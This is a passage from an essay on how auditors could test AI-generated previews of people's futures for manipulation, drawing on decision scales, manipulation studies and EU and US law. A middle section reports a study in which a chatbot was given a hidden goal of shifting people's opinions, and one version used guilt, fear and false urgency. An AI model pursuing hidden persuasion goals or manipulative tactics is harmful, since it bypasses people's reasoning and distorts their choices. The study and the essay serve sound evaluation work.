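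This measurement takes so long that the company may have replaced its image model twice by the time the first nurses report back. The slow test may be most useful for finding out which of the quick tests predict its results, so that auditors can rely on those for each new version.

### Records

The company's records cover what nobody can learn from the previews:

- **How many previews the system discarded.** Suppose the log shows that it makes 40 previews for each one a user sees, and a model that predicts clicks picks the winner. If the previews differ only by chance, the best-looking of 40 is on average 2.16 standard deviations above a typical one. If their attractiveness varies by 8 points on a 100-point scale, users see a future about 17 points too attractive.
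- **What the developer optimised the system for.** Training on clicks, purchases or satisfaction straight after viewing should worry an auditor more than training on ratings from people who have done the job.
- **Who paid, and for what.** Suppose a nursing college pays the company £300 per enrolment. If the 12-point rise from 30% to 42% carried over to real enrolments, every 1,000 people who saw the preview would bring the company an extra £36,000.

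Records can show that a company had the incentive and the means to distort its previews, but not whether the previews are distorted. Logs can also be incomplete, and they don't cover the search that took place during training. As a partial check, the auditor could send real users' requests to the system again, keep the first preview each time, and compare these with the previews the users ended up with. If the users' previews are much rosier, something is selecting them, though it may only be the users pressing "try again". The auditor would need the users' permission, because the previews show their faces and reveal what they hope for.

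### What the existing scales can add

Auditors might use questionnaires that health researchers have already tested. The most common is the Decisional Conflict Scale, which O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993) sets out in full. Its standard version has 16 statements, such as "I feel sure about what to choose" and "I know the risks and side effects of each option". People rate each from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The average rating, multiplied by 25, gives a score from 0 (no conflict) to 100. People who score below 25 tend to act on their decision, while those who score above 37.5 tend to put it off.

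The scale measures how people feel about a decision, so a misleading preview can improve their scores by making them feel good about it. Someone who has just watched a preview of herself graduating may strongly agree that she knows the risks, feels sure and has made an informed choice, which would give her a score of 0, the best possible. An accurate preview of a night shift might leave her torn and worsen her score. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* reports the view that conflict can be useful because it promotes proper deliberation.

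The statement "I am choosing without pressure from others" seems to be the weakest on the scale, though it looks designed to detect a push. In *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, Pozzar, Berry and Hong (2019) analysed answers from 473 men with prostate cancer. The questions about support and pressure had a reliability of 0.57, where 1 means that the questions measure the same thing with perfect consistency. Every other group of questions scored at least 0.85. A simplified version of the scale, given to men in a second trial, had a reliability of 0.34 for support. The second support question, which is the one about pressure if the questions follow the manual's order, provided the least information of the 12 analysed. People are also likely to read "others" as relatives and doctors, not a picture of themselves.

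Decisional conflict scores are also hard to interpret if readers don't know when in the decision researchers measured conflict. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (2019) reviewed 394 articles and found that most didn't report this timing.

A less common questionnaire comes closer to what an audit needs. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) describes the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which was developed for medical screening. It has eight questions on knowledge and four on the person's attitude to the screening test, and it records whether they went ahead with the test. A choice counts as informed only if the person knows enough and acts in line with their attitude. Critics object that researchers set different cut-offs for "good" knowledge and that the measure does not assess how people deliberated. If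 a preview changes a person's attitude as well as their choice, the two will still match, so the auditor should ask about attitudes before the person sees the preview.

Sprosen and colleagues examined 16 systematic reviews and concluded that health researchers still don't agree on what informed choice is or how to measure it. An auditor who reports a single score from one scale will therefore be open to challenge.

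Regret seems the natural thing to measure afterwards. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* lists the five statements of the Decision Regret Scale, including "It was the right decision" and "the choice did me a lot of harm". This scale also runs from 0 to 100. It has no standard cut-off, although researchers commonly treat scores above 25 as important regret, according to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*. The lack of a cut-off matters little in an audit, which can compare the average scores of randomly assigned groups.

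The bigger weakness is that the scale mostly captures regret about the option and its outcome, and not about how the person decided, as *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* points out. A well-informed nurse whose hospital closes may regret everything. A misled one who happens to get a kind manager may regret nothing. Researchers have found other problems with measuring regret:

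- It can grow over time, so the auditor has to ask every group after the same interval.
- *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors* warns that conflict and regret overlap when researchers measure both at once, after the decision. It recommends measuring conflict before the decision and regret later.
- Asking can cause it. In a breast cancer study that Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022) describe in *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, questions about regret made the patient feel regret on reflection.

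### What tests for manipulation have found

AI developers have begun testing whether their chatbots can manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest published example, with nine experiments on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction, or read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards the researchers measured changes in belief and offered participants chances to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

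The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave another version the same kind of goal without those instructions, and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less movement towards the chatbot's position, though this finding was exploratory.

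To judge a preview's effect, an auditor therefore has to measure people's choices as well as count suspicious features such as golden sunsets and grateful patients, because the previews with the most such features may not be the ones that change choices. Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless treat manipulative tactics as harmful in themselves, because they bypass a person's reasoning whether or not they work. On that view, the tactics are worth counting even if they have no measurable effect.

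The results also varied by subject and country. The chatbot was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. So a preview system that passes an audit for career advice in Britain could still fail one for cosmetic surgery in India.

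The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what the conversation added to a biased selection of facts. An audit could copy this design by adding a group that reads a one-sided preview as plain text, which would separate the effect of the picture from the effect of leaving out the alternative. But the experiments didn't test whether people ended up better informed, and they used only text and fictitious funds and supplements.

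Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so developers also use automated tests, where software judges how persuasive a model is. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight of these tests. The scores mixed a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to try, and models that refused only some tasks lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. The refusals were mostly on manipulation tasks. There is good reason to audit a preview system with ordinary requests, because an image generator might similarly refuse "make her want the operation" but produce the same flattering nose when a patient just asks how she would look.

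The developers' own safety rules set a much higher threshold for harm than an audit of previews would. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes one, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model well below that threshold could still persuade a few thousand people to choose the wrong career.

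### Who could require an audit

No law in the EU or the United States appears to require these five measurements, but several laws give authorities reasons to ask for some of them.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers techniques with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can break it without intending to. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

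An audit could supply evidence on most of these points. Measuring pull could help show whether people chose differently, forecast accuracy could help show whether they were less able to make an informed decision, and records could help show what the company was aiming for. "Significant harm" would be the hardest to establish. It might include having an unnecessary operation, but surely not buying an unflattering coat. As Akbulut and colleagues note, small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society, which a test based on significant harm may miss.

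The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, which many headlines called a delay, postponed only some rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that nothing already in force was rolled back, so the ban on manipulation still applies. The amendment also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) explains that these cover non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, not persuasion.

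Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label some generated content. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment left this date in place, and the Commission adopted its final guidelines on these rules on 20 July, according to Mayer Brown (2026). From such a label, the office worker can learn that her preview was AI-generated, but not that the system shows 98% of people succeeding. More usefully, consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the Act, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. One disappointed student is unlikely to pay for an experiment with 800 people, but an organisation suing on behalf of thousands might.

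Consumer law is probably the better tool for everyday previews, because it doesn't require significant harm. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a seller's overall presentation can be misleading even if every fact is correct, provided it is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. The directive also lets courts and authorities ask traders for evidence that their factual claims are accurate. If a preview implies a typical result, the obvious evidence would be its calibration.

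In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. The closest precedent is from 1965, when the Supreme Court considered a television advertisement in which shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper enough to shave it. The "sandpaper" was sand on plexiglass. The Court upheld the FTC's finding that the undisclosed mock-up was deceptive, even if the cream could have done what the advertisement claimed. A company might avoid that objection by labelling its preview as AI-generated, but it would still need a basis for any result it promises in the preview.

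Both sets of rules depend on someone selling something, so they don't normally cover election advertisements and are hard to apply to a free chatbot whose maker earns nothing from the user's choice.

Medical device rules could apply to previews of surgery. As adopted in 2017, the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for medical purposes, including prediction and prognosis. Software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs approval from an independent body. A clinic's simulation tool might therefore count as a device if its maker says it predicts surgical results, but the same tool might fall outside the rules if it is marketed as a way to "visualise your goals". In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016, but the exemption covers software for health professionals, not patients.

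If an AI tool needs this independent approval in the EU, the AI Act generally also treats it as high-risk. Its maker then has to keep automatic logs and state how accurate the system is, which would cover part of the calibration and records measurements. For AI in regulated products, the July amendment delayed these rules by 12 months, to August 2028.

A hospital or university could already ask for a preview system's calibration and symmetry results before signing a contract, and require access to the logs afterwards. It would also be well placed to measure forecast accuracy, because it knows which patients had the operation and which students finished the course.
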